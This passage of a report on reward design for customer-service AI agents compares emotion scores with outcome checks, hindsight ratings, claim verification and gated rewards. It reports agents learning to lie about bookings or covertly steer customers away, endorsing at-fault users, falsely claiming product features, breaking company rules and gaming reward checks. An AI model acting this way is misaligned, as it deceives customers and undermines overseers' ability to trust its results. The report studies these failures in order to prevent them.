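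The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the agent from learning to lie about the booking, but it learned instead to steer customers away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The reward was a simulated rating rather than a detected emotion, and the booking tool failed every time, which no real one does. Still, this test is closer to the false promise on day 45 than anything LUSTER or RLVER was tested on, and here most customers do not benefit. Shrewd customers are no better off than trusting ones, because neither can see whether the tool worked.

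### Released models and the tests that missed the change

Zhang and colleagues checked several publicly released models that other researchers had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their base models did. The largest increase was in Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64%. The researchers had predicted the effect in two particular models, but only one showed it clearly. The empathy-trained models also differ from their base models in training data and method, so the comparison cannot show that the user mix caused the effect.

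Common benchmarks showed little sign of a problem in the researchers' own agents. On a standard sycophancy test, the Qwen agents scored within about four points of the original model, even though their endorsement of people at fault had risen by 6 to 25 points. A test of validation also missed the change because it counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply tells the person they were wrong.

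Another group tested RLVER's agents against difficult users in *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026). They ran 480 conversations with RLVER agents and untrained models, in which simulated users did things like escalate, deny what had happened or demand unconditional validation. The best-known RLVER agent finished with an average simulated mood score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. But the two did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they tracked the user's emotional state. The study did not measure whether the agents endorsed users who were at fault, so some of the high scores could have come from giving in to users' demands.

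### From quarrels to refunds

Nobody has repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a service agent. If the same thing happened at a refund desk, the agent would agree more readily with customers, whether or not they were entitled to a refund. Customers whom the old agent wrongly turned away would gain. The customer on day 45 would be more likely to be told that the company owes them money, even after asking for a straight answer.

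The effect may be weaker in customer service, because company rules usually settle a refund claim more firmly than Reddit readers settle a quarrel, and a payment system can block a refund the agent should not give. Zhang and colleagues used one family of simulated users, and the effect depends on those users rewarding agreement more strongly than other people reward candour. We don't know how many real customers want validation or how strongly their emotion scores would show it.

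Zhang and colleagues tried penalising the agent for endorsing people who wanted reflection or debate, but the effect varied between runs and sometimes reversed. They did not test the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy. They suggest auditing the mix of simulated users and adding some who reward the agent for challenging them.

### Does it pay to sound angry?

Anger is often plain from a customer's first message, while a private wish for validation is hard for an agent to spot. The agent can therefore treat angry customers differently, which gives customers a reason to sound angrier than they are.

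Some customers already believe that aggression brings them better compensation, according to research cited in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (2019). Glikson, Rees and colleagues tested this belief on human service employees in four studies. Smith School of Business' *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get Grease or Glue?* describes how participants rated a complaining customer's emotional state, replied to the complaint and decided how much compensation to award.

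The result depended on the employee's attitude to hierarchy, which psychologists call power distance. Employees who readily accepted differences in status gave less to intensely angry customers than to mildly angry ones, because they found intense anger inappropriate. Employees who were less accepting of hierarchy gave more to the intensely angry customers, because they felt threatened. When the researchers reduced the sense of threat, these employees also gave more to the mildly angry customers than to the intensely angry ones.

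Glikson and colleagues also describe negotiation research in which mild and moderate anger won more concessions than intense anger or none. Shouting works on some human agents, but a firm complaint may well work better on others. These experiments measure the reward for displaying anger, not how many customers fake it.

An emotion reward could teach an AI service agent a similar habit, even though the agent has no status to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an angry customer's reaction scores 0.8 for an undeserved credit and 0.3 for a correct refusal, while a calm customer's scores 0.7 and 0.6. If the agent initially gives the credit 5% of the time, the drift formula with β = 0.3 puts the rate after training at 22% for angry customers and 7% for calm ones. Angry customers would then get credits more often than equally undeserving calm ones.

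Angry customers gain from this training only if their anger subsides when the agent gives in. A customer who stays furious gives the agent about the same low score for a credit as for a refusal, so training does not favour the credit. Performed anger is more likely to subside, since someone shouting to get a credit can stop once they have it. It may also be easier to detect, because emotion detectors are more accurate on actors' voices than on real callers'.

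#### How language-model agents respond to angry customers

The most direct evidence comes from *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), in which language models played both buyer and seller and haggled over 350 real products. Each model was told to act neutral or to show one of five emotions. Sellers cut prices almost three times as fast per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. But only 0.39% of negotiations with angry buyers ended in a deal and 87% ended in rejection, while 28.91% of negotiations with happy buyers ended in a deal.

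Buyers who showed anger got better offers but almost never accepted them. Fearful buyers reached a deal in only 3.5% of negotiations, but when they did, they got the largest discounts, averaging 17.4% compared with 10.1% for happy buyers.

These results apply only loosely to customer service. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so a deal should have been impossible. The models are now old, and they were prompted to act out emotions. Negotiations with angry buyers also lasted about 6 rounds rather than 14, which would exaggerate how fast sellers gave way if sellers make their biggest cuts early. A real customer who gets a good offer by sounding angry can accept it.

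*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 service tasks in ten areas, such as airlines and telecoms, with simulated customers whose emotions ranged from anger to enjoyment. Customers could leave if they became dissatisfied. Each agent tried each task three times. With one simulator, the best agent succeeded in 78.6% of attempts but completed only 66.5% of tasks all three times. With another simulator, the best figures were 55.9% and 32.2%. Every customer in these results had an assigned emotion, so we can't tell how many failures the emotion caused.

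Agents also broke company rules, and even the stronger ones did so in up to 91% of cases under some emotional conditions in telecoms and up to 67% in telehealth. The analysis focused on violations such as acting without the customer's confirmation, so it does not show that agents gave emotional customers refunds they weren't owed. Singh and colleagues also found that empathetic replies came with more follow-up questions in every group of models. Empathy was associated with slightly more success in several groups when the customer was sad, and with less success when the customer was happy. An upset customer may therefore get a kinder, longer conversation but no more help.

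Developers can also train or test agents with more hostile simulated customers. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) gives impatient simulated customers three behaviours based on marketing research: abuse, threats and urging. These customers lose patience when the agent is slow or keeps failing, so they test how it handles anger it has caused. Developers would need a different simulator to model customers who open with a threat because threats have worked before.

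### Customers whose feelings barely register

A detector can be more accurate for some groups of customers than for others. Among people whose voices have been flattened by illness, for example, it might recognise 40% of those who are pleased and wrongly flag 30% of the rest. The difference between those rates is 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example, so these customers' reactions would count for a fifth as much in training.

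Suppose these customers make up 20% of callers (again, an invented number), and the agent can either hurry to the next question or pause and repeat the details.

| | Hurrying pleases | Pausing pleases | Effect on the reward of hurrying instead of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most callers (80%) | 55% | 50% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = +0.020 |
| Callers with flattened voices (20%) | 30% | 90% | 0.2 × 0.1 × −0.60 = −0.012 |
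| All callers | 50% | 58% | +0.008 |

Pausing pleases more callers overall, but hurrying earns the higher reward. This can happen when the detector is less sensitive to some people than to others, even if its average score isn't biased against anyone. If it labelled a group's displeased members as pleased more often than it did the pleased members, training would favour the replies that group disliked.

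LUSTER compares replies to the same message, which magnifies small differences in score when the scale is fine. A customer with muted reactions can then count as much as an expressive one. On a scale of only +1, 0 and −1, however, a reserved customer may score 0 for all six replies and so have no influence on training.

Customers may also stay quiet because of what they consider proper. Glikson and colleagues cite a comparison of France, Israel, Singapore and the United States that found people in Singapore the least tolerant of showing anger in service and people in Israel the most. Other studies they cite found that customers who accept hierarchy more readily also expect less of a service and put up with more failures. Even with a perfect detector, an agent trained on emotion could learn little from these customers about its mistakes, because poor service may not upset them much.

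Nobody seems to have measured how unequal this influence is in a deployed service agent. The experiments with simulated customers could not reveal it, because each simulated customer reports its own emotion score no matter how little it says.

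## What could be measured instead?

Companies can judge or train a service agent on what happened to the customer's problem instead of on how the customer seemed. They can check their own records, count the customers who come back, or compare the agent's statements with the facts. An agent can raise each of these measures without helping anyone, but several detect the false promises that an emotion score rewards.

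### A thousand chats and three success rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service agent handles 1,000 chats, and 700 of them end without a human agent. Of those 700 customers, 150 return within a week because they still have the problem, and another 100 give up. The company can truthfully report that the agent *contained* 70% of chats, handled 55% without repeat contact, or resolved 45%, and it could advertise any of these figures as its "resolution rate".

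The choice can also change which of two agents looks better. Agent A in the table is the one just described, and agent B passes more of the difficult chats to human agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that end without a human agent | 700 | 600 |
| Customers who return within a week | 150 | 50 |
| Customers who give up | 100 | 50 |
| Contained | 70% | 60% |
| Without repeat contact | 55% | 55% |
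| Resolved | 45% | 50% |

Agent A scores higher on containment, agent B scores higher on resolution, and the two score about the same on repeat contact. Resolution is the hardest of the three to measure, because customers who give up and customers whose problems are solved both stop contacting the company.

The main alternatives to an emotion score differ in how soon they arrive, what they cost and how they fail:

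| Measure | When it arrives | Main cost | How an agent could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the company's records | At once | Defining the correct result for each task | Do nothing when the correct result is no change |
| Customer's confirmation | Within minutes, or never | Very little | Promise something that fails later |
| No repeat contact | After days or weeks | Linking contacts across channels | Wear customers out, or quote long waiting times |
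| Rating after the consequences | After weeks, unless simulated | A second survey, or a good simulator | Give away money the company doesn't owe |
| Check of each factual claim | Within seconds | An up-to-date knowledge base and a reliable judge | Say little that anyone could check |
| Expert review of a sample | After days | Skilled staff | Learn what reviewers look for |

### What companies charge for

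Companies that charge per resolution have had to write down what counts as one. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin charges $0.99 for each resolution, whether confirmed or assumed. A customer confirms a resolution by writing something like "Ok thanks". A resolution is assumed if the customer leaves after an answer and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours.

A client therefore pays when a frustrated customer leaves. Fin is supposed to pass frustrated customers to a human agent, free of charge, but only if it detects the frustration. The client can also pay when a customer has asked for a person, because the conversation still counts as resolved if Fin is set to collect more information first and the customer stops replying. But Fin charges nothing when a customer ignores a clarifying question, and it deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation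 for more help.

Zendesk, which also sells service agents, introduced a stricter definition of resolution on 18 May 2026. Zendesk waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up, then a language model judges from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Conversations that pass count as "verified" resolutions, while those that fail are labelled "contained" and don't use up the client's allowance. HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. Zendesk complains that the definition of resolution "varies wildly" across the market.

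In the example of 1,000 chats, suppose that 60 of the 150 returning customers reopen the same conversation and the other 90 telephone instead. Under Fin's rule, the client pays $633.60 for 640 resolutions, which is $1.41 for each of the 450 problems the agent solved.

The false promise on day 45 would probably pass both companies' tests. The customer writes "thanks", which Fin counts as a confirmed resolution. If the agent has also said the money will take ten working days, the customer has no reason to complain within Zendesk's 72 hours, and the language model then evaluates a conversation that looks like a success.

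The seller also has a financial interest in the result. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* acknowledges that detecting resolutions accurately "directly impacts our revenue". Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* accuses other vendors of a conflict of interest because their AI grades the conversations that determine their billing. The criticism seems to apply to Fin too, since one of its own models classifies customers' replies as positive, negative or neither.

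A generous definition of resolution does more harm when a company also trains on it. VentureBeat reports a 73.1% resolution rate for Apex 1.0, which Intercom trained on resolution outcomes, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If those figures include assumed resolutions, some of the two-point gain could come from customers who gave up. Fin advertises its newer models by their confirmed resolutions, which is a better choice because it excludes customers who went silent, although it still includes customers who said thanks after being misled.

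### When customers come back

Unlike confirmation, repeat contact can reveal a problem that the customer discovered only after the chat. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a request on Intercom's user forum, points out that a customer may confirm an answer in good faith and later find out that it was wrong. It asks Intercom to report how many customers return, and Intercom has marked the request as released.

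Companies can easily miss customers who return through another channel. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), on the same forum, points out that Fin's deduction applies when the customer reopens the original conversation. The 90 customers who telephoned in the example would not trigger it.

Measuring repeat contact counts a customer who returns with an unrelated question as a failure and one who gives up as a success. A one-week window can detect a missing refund that was promised within three days, but not one promised within ten working days. An agent trained to reduce repeat contact within a week could therefore learn to quote longer waiting times.

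A company could call a random sample of silent customers to estimate how many gave up. In the example, 550 of agent A's customers neither reached a human agent nor came back. If the company called 55 of them, it would find about ten who had given up. That is too few to train on directly, but enough for the company to see that its 55% figure is too high.

### Checking the company's records

When a service agent books, cancels or refunds, it changes a database, and a program can compare the result with the correct one. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the older τ-bench test on this principle. Its tasks can check whether the database ended up in the right state, whether the agent communicated the required information, whether it took the required actions, and whether a statement such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" is true of the conversation.

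The new telecoms tasks also give the simulated customer a mock telephone. If the phone has no mobile data because it is in airplane mode, the agent cannot turn the setting off itself and has to get the customer to do it. The test then checks whether the phone is connected, regardless of how satisfied the customer sounds.

Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small parts. Each part contains code that creates a fault, the steps that fix it, and a check that the fault is gone. Combining the parts gave 2,285 tasks, and they use 114 of them. A program confirms that each task can be solved and that it stays unsolved until the last step is complete.

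Checking whether the customer's problem was fixed can reward clear and patient communication without measuring emotion. If an agent confuses a customer whose phone is disconnected, the phone stays disconnected and the agent fails. Agents did about 20 percentage points worse when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

#### When the correct change is no change

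Refusals are harder to check, because the right action may leave the database unchanged. On day 45, the company rules forbid a refund, so a test could require that the agent issue none. All four replies would pass, including the one that falsely promises a refund, because the agent cannot issue it.

| Reply | Passes if the test forbids a refund | Passes if the test also requires a repair request |
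|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct refusal, repair arranged | Yes | Yes |
| (b) False promise | Yes | No |
| (c) Warm apology, no help | Yes | No |
| (d) Curt refusal | Yes | No |

The second test works because the customer has an alternative that would be recorded in the database. If the warranty had expired too, an honest refusal and a false promise would leave the database in the same state, and only the conversation could distinguish them. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* describes the communication check as covering essential information such as policy details. For the refund, the check could require the agent to say that the deadline has passed. It would also need to fail an agent that says this and then promises the money anyway.

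Somebody has to define the correct result before the conversation starts, which is practical in a test but not for every real customer. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of conversations in the older retail tasks, and critical errors in 12%. In telecoms, where the mock phone constrains what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. An agent trained on such tasks will sometimes lose its reward because of the simulated customer's mistake.

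#### Training on the checks

In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used these checks as a reward on the retail tasks, which include cancellations, exchanges and returns. The agent earns 1 point if it leaves the database correct and communicates the required information, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers also had to stop the agent from taking shortcuts. They subtracted 0.5 if it changed a record without first verifying the customer's identity, 0.15 for each consecutive repeat of a database request, 0.1 for a badly formed request, and a little for excessive length.

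The main idea is to have the agent practice on tasks that target its recurring mistakes. One language model reads the agent's failed conversations and lists these mistakes, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product. Another writes the new tasks. It first carries out a valid series of actions in the database and then writes a customer request that calls for those actions, so the task is certain to have a solution.

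The table shows success rates for a small model with 4 billion parameters. The supervised training consisted of imitating 2,872 example conversations.

| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on targeted tasks | 74.9% | 78.1% |

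With targeted training, the original model completed 51.2% of tasks in all three attempts, up from 43.2%. The retail test has only 115 tasks, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the larger gains are encouraging.

The fall from 74.3% to 68.1% shows that a reward based on outcomes is not safe by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent may have fallen into repetitive loops or exploited flaws in the reward. The experiment covered one model in one kind of shop, with simulated customers.

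### Asking again once the outcome is known

Asking customers to rate their satisfaction after they know the consequences would catch many false promises. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chatbots that advise shoppers in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation").

In the main experiment, a shop offers three products. The chatbot has a full table of their features, while the customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the features only by asking. After the conversation, the customer buys a product or leaves. Liang and colleagues define the *true utility* of the result as follows:

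- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 therefore gets a utility of 0.8.

A language model played the customers and chose which conversation in each pair had the service it preferred. In the ordinary version it chose right after the purchase decision, while in the hindsight version it was first told whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained chatbots on each kind of feedback.

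When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight truthfully said that none of the products had it.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the two chatbots. Participants gave one rating after their decision and another after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which gives the regret rate.

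| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed its customers right after the chat would find almost no difference between the two chatbots. The immediate rating correlated with true utility only for the chatbot trained with hindsight. A rating that is informative for an honest agent can therefore be nearly useless for one that has learned to mislead.

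#### Why hindsight removes the reward for false hope

An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects to happen:

immediate value = sum of (probability the customer expects × value of the outcome)

A chatbot can raise this number by changing the customer's expectations. Measuring in hindsight replaces the customer's expected probability with the actual outcome, or with a simulated one that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

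In the refund example, suppose that a refund is worth 1 to the customer and a repair 0.6. After the false promise, the customer is 95% sure of getting the refund, so the immediate value is 0.95. After the correct refusal, the customer is 90% sure of a successful repair, so the immediate value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the refund never arrives and the repair succeeds 90% of the time, the values in hindsight are 0 and 0.54, so the correct refusal now has the higher value. These numbers are again invented.

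Simulation also means the agent does not have to wait weeks for its reward. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be perfectly accurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer as long as the errors do not depend on what it said. For a refund, however, the simulator would need to include the company rules, because paying out every promised refund would reward the false promise again.

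Hindsight ratings correct for false expectations, but a customer who was correctly refused a refund may still resent the 30-day limit a month later. And if an agent can issue refunds that break company rules, a customer who receives one will be delighted both immediately and in hindsight. Hindsight ratings therefore still need to be checked against the company's records.

The shoppers were also told exactly what to want, and the feedback covered that one requirement. Real customers may never find out that an agent misled them, for example about a fee they did not have to pay.

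### Reading satisfaction from behaviour

What customers click, read and search for next can also indicate how satisfied they are. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used such behavior to predict how satisfied people were with AI overviews, the generated summaries above search results. Their data included 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people, who rated the summary on a five-point scale in a pop-up questionnaire.

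The same behaviour can have opposite meanings. In an ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds reading a page usually suggests that the page was useful. After an AI overview, it may mean that the overview left the question unanswered or made the person curious to read more.

The researchers' system, STaRS, therefore uses a language model to label each action, in context, as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neither, before predicting the overall rating. Its reinforcement learning reward depends partly on interpreting influential actions correctly, because it could otherwise predict the right rating from misinterpreted actions. STaRS outperformed the other methods on the search data and on data from a laboratory study of 31 people.

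A system like STaRS could help a service company, which also has to interpret ambiguous behavior. A customer who opens the warranty page after a chat may be following the agent's advice, or may be checking it because it sounded wrong. But STaRS learns to predict ratings, so it has the same weaknesses they do. A customer who believes an agent's false promise has no reason to search further, and will behave like a satisfied customer.

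### Checking each claim

An agent's statements can be checked before anyone knows how the customer's case turns out. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built a reward on this idea and tested the resulting agent with real customers. The agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers bonuses for inviting friends.

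Training the AI agent to imitate past replies by human agents, the obvious approach, would have taught it to make claims that its own sources don't fully support, because human agents can consult records that it cannot. When the researchers split 2,760 human replies into 8,680 factual claims, the AI agent's sources fully supported only 74.8% of the claims.

The reward instead uses two measures. *Precision* is how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports its claims. *Coverage* is how much of the verified content of the human reply appears in the agent's answer. The core of the final reward is:

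precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

Suppose the agent makes four claims, the evidence supports three of them, and the reply covers half of the verified content. Its precision is 0.75 and its reward is 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. If the agent drops the unsupported claim, the reward rises to 0.65. A true statement that covers nothing the customer needed gets a reward of 0.3. If the only claim in the reply is the false promise of a refund, the reward is zero.

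The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model and tested it on 500 past conversations that had needed a human agent. They used language models to judge the results. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that contained an unsupported or distorted statement or broke a rule about what to tell customers. "Met the need" is the share of all outcomes, including handovers to a human agent, that addressed what the customer wanted.

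| Training | Hallucination rate | Met the need | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Supervised, imitating GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Reward for precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Reward for coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

When used alone, precision encouraged short, evasive replies, and coverage did not limit what the agent could add. The final agent made the fewest unsupported claims and answered most often, but it met the customer's need less often than the supervised agent. Another supervised agent, trained on human replies rewritten to remove unsupported claims, met the need in only 55.2% of cases.

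The hallucination rate leaves out conversations in which the agent did not answer. Counting them makes the final agent look better, because about 81% of all its conversations ended in a text answer with no flagged error, compared with 52% for the supervised agent. But an accurate answer can still fail to address the customer's question.

The agent also got around the checks during development. Under an earlier version of the reward, it almost stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memory. The researchers added a small bonus for retrieving the relevant sections, which lowered the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%. Doubling the bonus raised the rate to 30.7%, possibly because the agent could then reach the maximum reward with a less accurate answer.

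A supported claim can also be the wrong thing to say. For example, the agent's records might show the inviter's bonus, which the agent is not supposed to tell the invited friend. A separate penalty for breaking such rules reduced the hallucination rate from 26.7% to 17.2%. Checking claims also reveals little about replies without factual claims, such as a warm apology that offers no help, so the researchers had to reduce the credit for such replies.

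#### The test with real customers

Stoianov and colleagues then compared the final system with the bank's existing bot, which followed fixed dialogue paths. Over eight days, they randomly assigned about 17,500 conversations to each.

| | Existing bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human agent | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

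The researchers note that a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one, so the other rows matter too. An agent that just got rid of customers would probably have raised both the closure rate and repeat contact. Here repeat contact and errors both fell, though some customers may still have given up or returned after the 48 hours.

This is the strongest evidence from real customers for any of these alternatives, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the new system also had a better knowledge base and better tools than the old bot. In an earlier nine-day trial, the final agent closed 84.4% of conversations and the supervised agent closed 82.2%, a much smaller difference. The agent could only look up information, so the study does not show how the reward would work for an agent that issues refunds.

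### What experts find in a sample

Reviewers who know the company rules can spot a false promise on the day the agent makes it, even if the customer is delighted. In Stoianov and colleagues' live tests, professional assessors found critical errors in 3.1% of the conversations they reviewed from the supervised agent and 0.9% of those from the final agent. They later reviewed 722 segments of the final agent's conversations and found critical errors in 0.7%, or about five. Such reviews cover far too few conversations to provide a reward for every reply, but a company can use them to check whether its automatic measures still work.

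Expert reviewers make mistakes too. The researchers compared their automatic judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers, each with at least three reviews. In 139 of these answers, the reviewers' software had corrupted currency symbols that were correct in the agent's original reply, and the reviewers flagged them. The reviewers also missed 40 answers that left out required information. The automatic judge missed 103 substantive errors that the reviewers caught.

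Expert reviews can also improve the reward. From reviews of 674 answers, the researchers wrote 14 yes-or-no checks and kept the ten that the agent often failed and human agents failed much less often. Recurring errors included confusing the inviter with the friend, not saying when the bonus would arrive, and ignoring a customer's frustration. The researchers then replaced the general rule penalty with penalties for failing these checks and for missing the customer's need. The share of outcomes that met the need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and the hallucination rate fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. However, once the checks are part of the reward, the agent can learn to pass them without satisfying the customer, so the company needs new reviews.

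A reply that an automatic judge rates as more helpful may not work better with customers. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of the agent to follow the structure and tone of model answers by human agents. An automatic judge, calibrated against human preferences, rated this version's replies above the final agent's in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. With real customers, this version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human agent, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

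## Can emotion stay as one part of the reward?

An emotion score can capture what an outcome check misses, such as whether a refusal was curt or tactful. Developers can keep some of that information by adding emotion to a reward for task success, or counting it only when the agent handled the task correctly. They can also limit what the agent spends on pleasing people, penalise it for validating them, or use emotion only as an input.

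### Adding emotion to task success

LUSTER uses a weighted sum. For each reply, Feng and colleagues calculate:

combined reward = 0.1 × task advantage + emotion advantage

The task matters more than its weight of 0.1 suggests, because the two parts of the reward have very different scales. Success is worth 120 points more than failure, while the emotion advantage is measured in standard deviations within a group of six replies. A reply one standard deviation more pleasing than average therefore offsets a loss of 10 task points, or about 8 percentage points in the chance of success. A false promise that was certain to fail would lose far more than that, provided the task part of the reward registered the failure.

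The task part of LUSTER's reward can miss some failures because it comes from a network that receives the type of action but not the details. For example, the network's input might show that the agent stated a departure time, but not which time. If two replies to the same message give different times, the task part scores them equally, and any difference in reward comes from the customer's reaction. This may help explain why the Llama version trained on both rewards made slightly more content errors (1.71%) than the same model before reinforcement learning (1.50%).

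The right weight also seems to depend on the model. Adding the emotion reward to the success reward made simulated customers a little happier when the model was Llama and a little less happy when it was Phi. The researchers conclude that the weighting needs more care.

### Counting emotion only after a correct outcome

A gate multiplies the emotion score by the result of a task check, so a pleasant reply that fails the check earns nothing. The two designs are:

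sum: reward = emotion + w × check

gate: reward = emotion × check

The check is 1 if the reply passes and 0 if it fails, and w is the weight on the task. The table applies both designs to the refund request on day 45, using the same invented emotion scores as before. The accurate check passes only the correct refusal with a repair. The weak check only tests that the agent issued no refund, so all four replies pass.

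| Reward | (a) correct refusal, repair | (b) false promise | (c) warm apology | (d) curt refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion alone | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sum, w = 0.2, accurate check | 0.8 | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sum, w = 1, accurate check | **1.6** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gate, accurate check | **0.6** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, w = 1, weak check | 1.6 | **1.9** | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gate, weak check | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

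With an accurate check, the correct refusal scores higher under the sum once w is above 0.3, the gap between the two emotion scores. It also scores higher under the gate, which has no weight to choose. With the weak check, the false promise scores higher under both designs, and no value of w helps because every reply gets the same bonus.

Most real checks are somewhere in between. Suppose a check passes the correct refusal 90% of the time and the false promise 70% of the time. With the gate, the refusal earns an average reward of 0.54 and the false promise earns 0.63. With the sum, the false promise also scores higher when w is 1, by 1.6 to 1.5, but the refusal scores higher when w is 2, by 2.4 to 2.3. So a gate is not always the safer choice. In this example, it rewards the false promise more than the refusal whenever the false promise passes the check more than two-thirds as often.

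A developer can make the gate sturdier by giving most of the reward for passing and only a small bonus for mood:

reward = check × (1 + 0.5 × emotion)

With the same unreliable check, the refusal now receives an average reward of 1.17 and the false promise 1.02. Training still favors tactful refusals over blunt ones because they earn a larger bonus.

*SpeechGym* (2026), an environment for training voice agents, uses a strict gate. It takes its reward from τ²-bench, which multiplies the scores for all the conditions a task requires, such as leaving the database in the correct final state and giving the customer the necessary information. If any condition fails, the whole conversation earns zero. SpeechGym does not reward emotion, but a developer could multiply this reward by a mood bonus.

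Strict gates can hold back learning early in training. If none of an agent's replies solves the problem, they all earn zero, and the agent doesn't learn even that a warm apology is better than a curt refusal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, addresses this problem for agents that use websites. It recommends applying safety and format rewards at all times, rewarding progress when a program can verify it, and adding optional bonuses only after success or verified progress. For example, a service agent could earn some reward for correctly identifying the order, and only then become eligible for the mood bonus.

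A gate can also be partial. Stoianov and colleagues multiplied one version of their reward for the bank's referral agent by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is a language model's score for how well the reply followed the response rules. They used this gate on factual accuracy and coverage, not on emotion. In the refund example, it would cut the false promise's reward from 0.9 to 0.36 if g were zero. But if the correct refusal kept its full 0.6, the false promise would still earn more whenever its g was above 0.44.

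### A limit on vouchers

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has tested a reward that accounts for the cost of concessions. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, published in February 2026, describes InteractCS-RL, a system that trains agents to handle complaints about late, damaged and missing food. The agent cannot issue refunds or send another meal, but it can give one voucher per conversation. The researchers wanted it to give vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

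The simulated customers are based on 43 profiles that language models extracted from real service records. The profiles describe how people communicate, share information, handle conflict and control their emotions. Each customer also has one of four aims: a full refund and nothing else, a refund if possible, any compensation, or just an acknowledgement. The agent does not receive the profile or the aim.

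At the end of the conversation, the simulated customer gives a satisfaction score that reflects both whether the problem was resolved and how the customer feels. The score is a single number, so a rise could come from either. A second language model grades each of the agent's turns on whether it suits the customer, fits the stage of the conversation, is well written and follows the company rules. The reward for a turn, before normalisation, is:

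reward = final satisfaction + turn quality − λ × voucher

The last term applies only when the agent issues a voucher, and λ is the price.

#### How the penalty adjusts itself

Choosing λ by hand is difficult, because a price that is too low has little effect and one that is too high stops the agent from giving vouchers that customers deserve. InteractCS-RL therefore sets λ with a PID controller, the kind of mechanism that holds a car at a chosen speed. After each training step, it compares the voucher rate with the target and updates the price:

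error = voucher rate − target

new λ = old λ + K_P × error + K_I × (sum of errors so far) + K_D × (change in error)

The first correction responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each. The penalty weight starts at 0 and must stay between 0 and 5.

Suppose the target is 30%, K_P is 0.2, K_I is 0.07 and K_D is 0. If the agent gives vouchers in 50% of conversations in the first step, the error is 0.20 and λ rises from 0 to 0.054. If the rate is 40% in the second step, λ rises to 0.095. If the rate drops to 28% in the third step, just below the target, λ still rises to 0.111 because the earlier errors remain in the sum. The controller can therefore push the voucher rate lower than necessary before λ falls.

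The training curves show a similar pattern. Voucher use fell for roughly the first 40 steps, then recovered. With a 30% target, it settled at about 28%. With a 20% target, the price jumped again when the agent began giving more vouchers, and voucher use settled at about 20%.

#### Did the agent buy satisfaction?

The researchers tested the agents on 80 simulated customers, three times each. They used a different language model to play the customers than in training, so the agents could not succeed just by learning the training simulator's quirks. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the harder setting, where customers were less cooperative and mostly insisted on a full refund.

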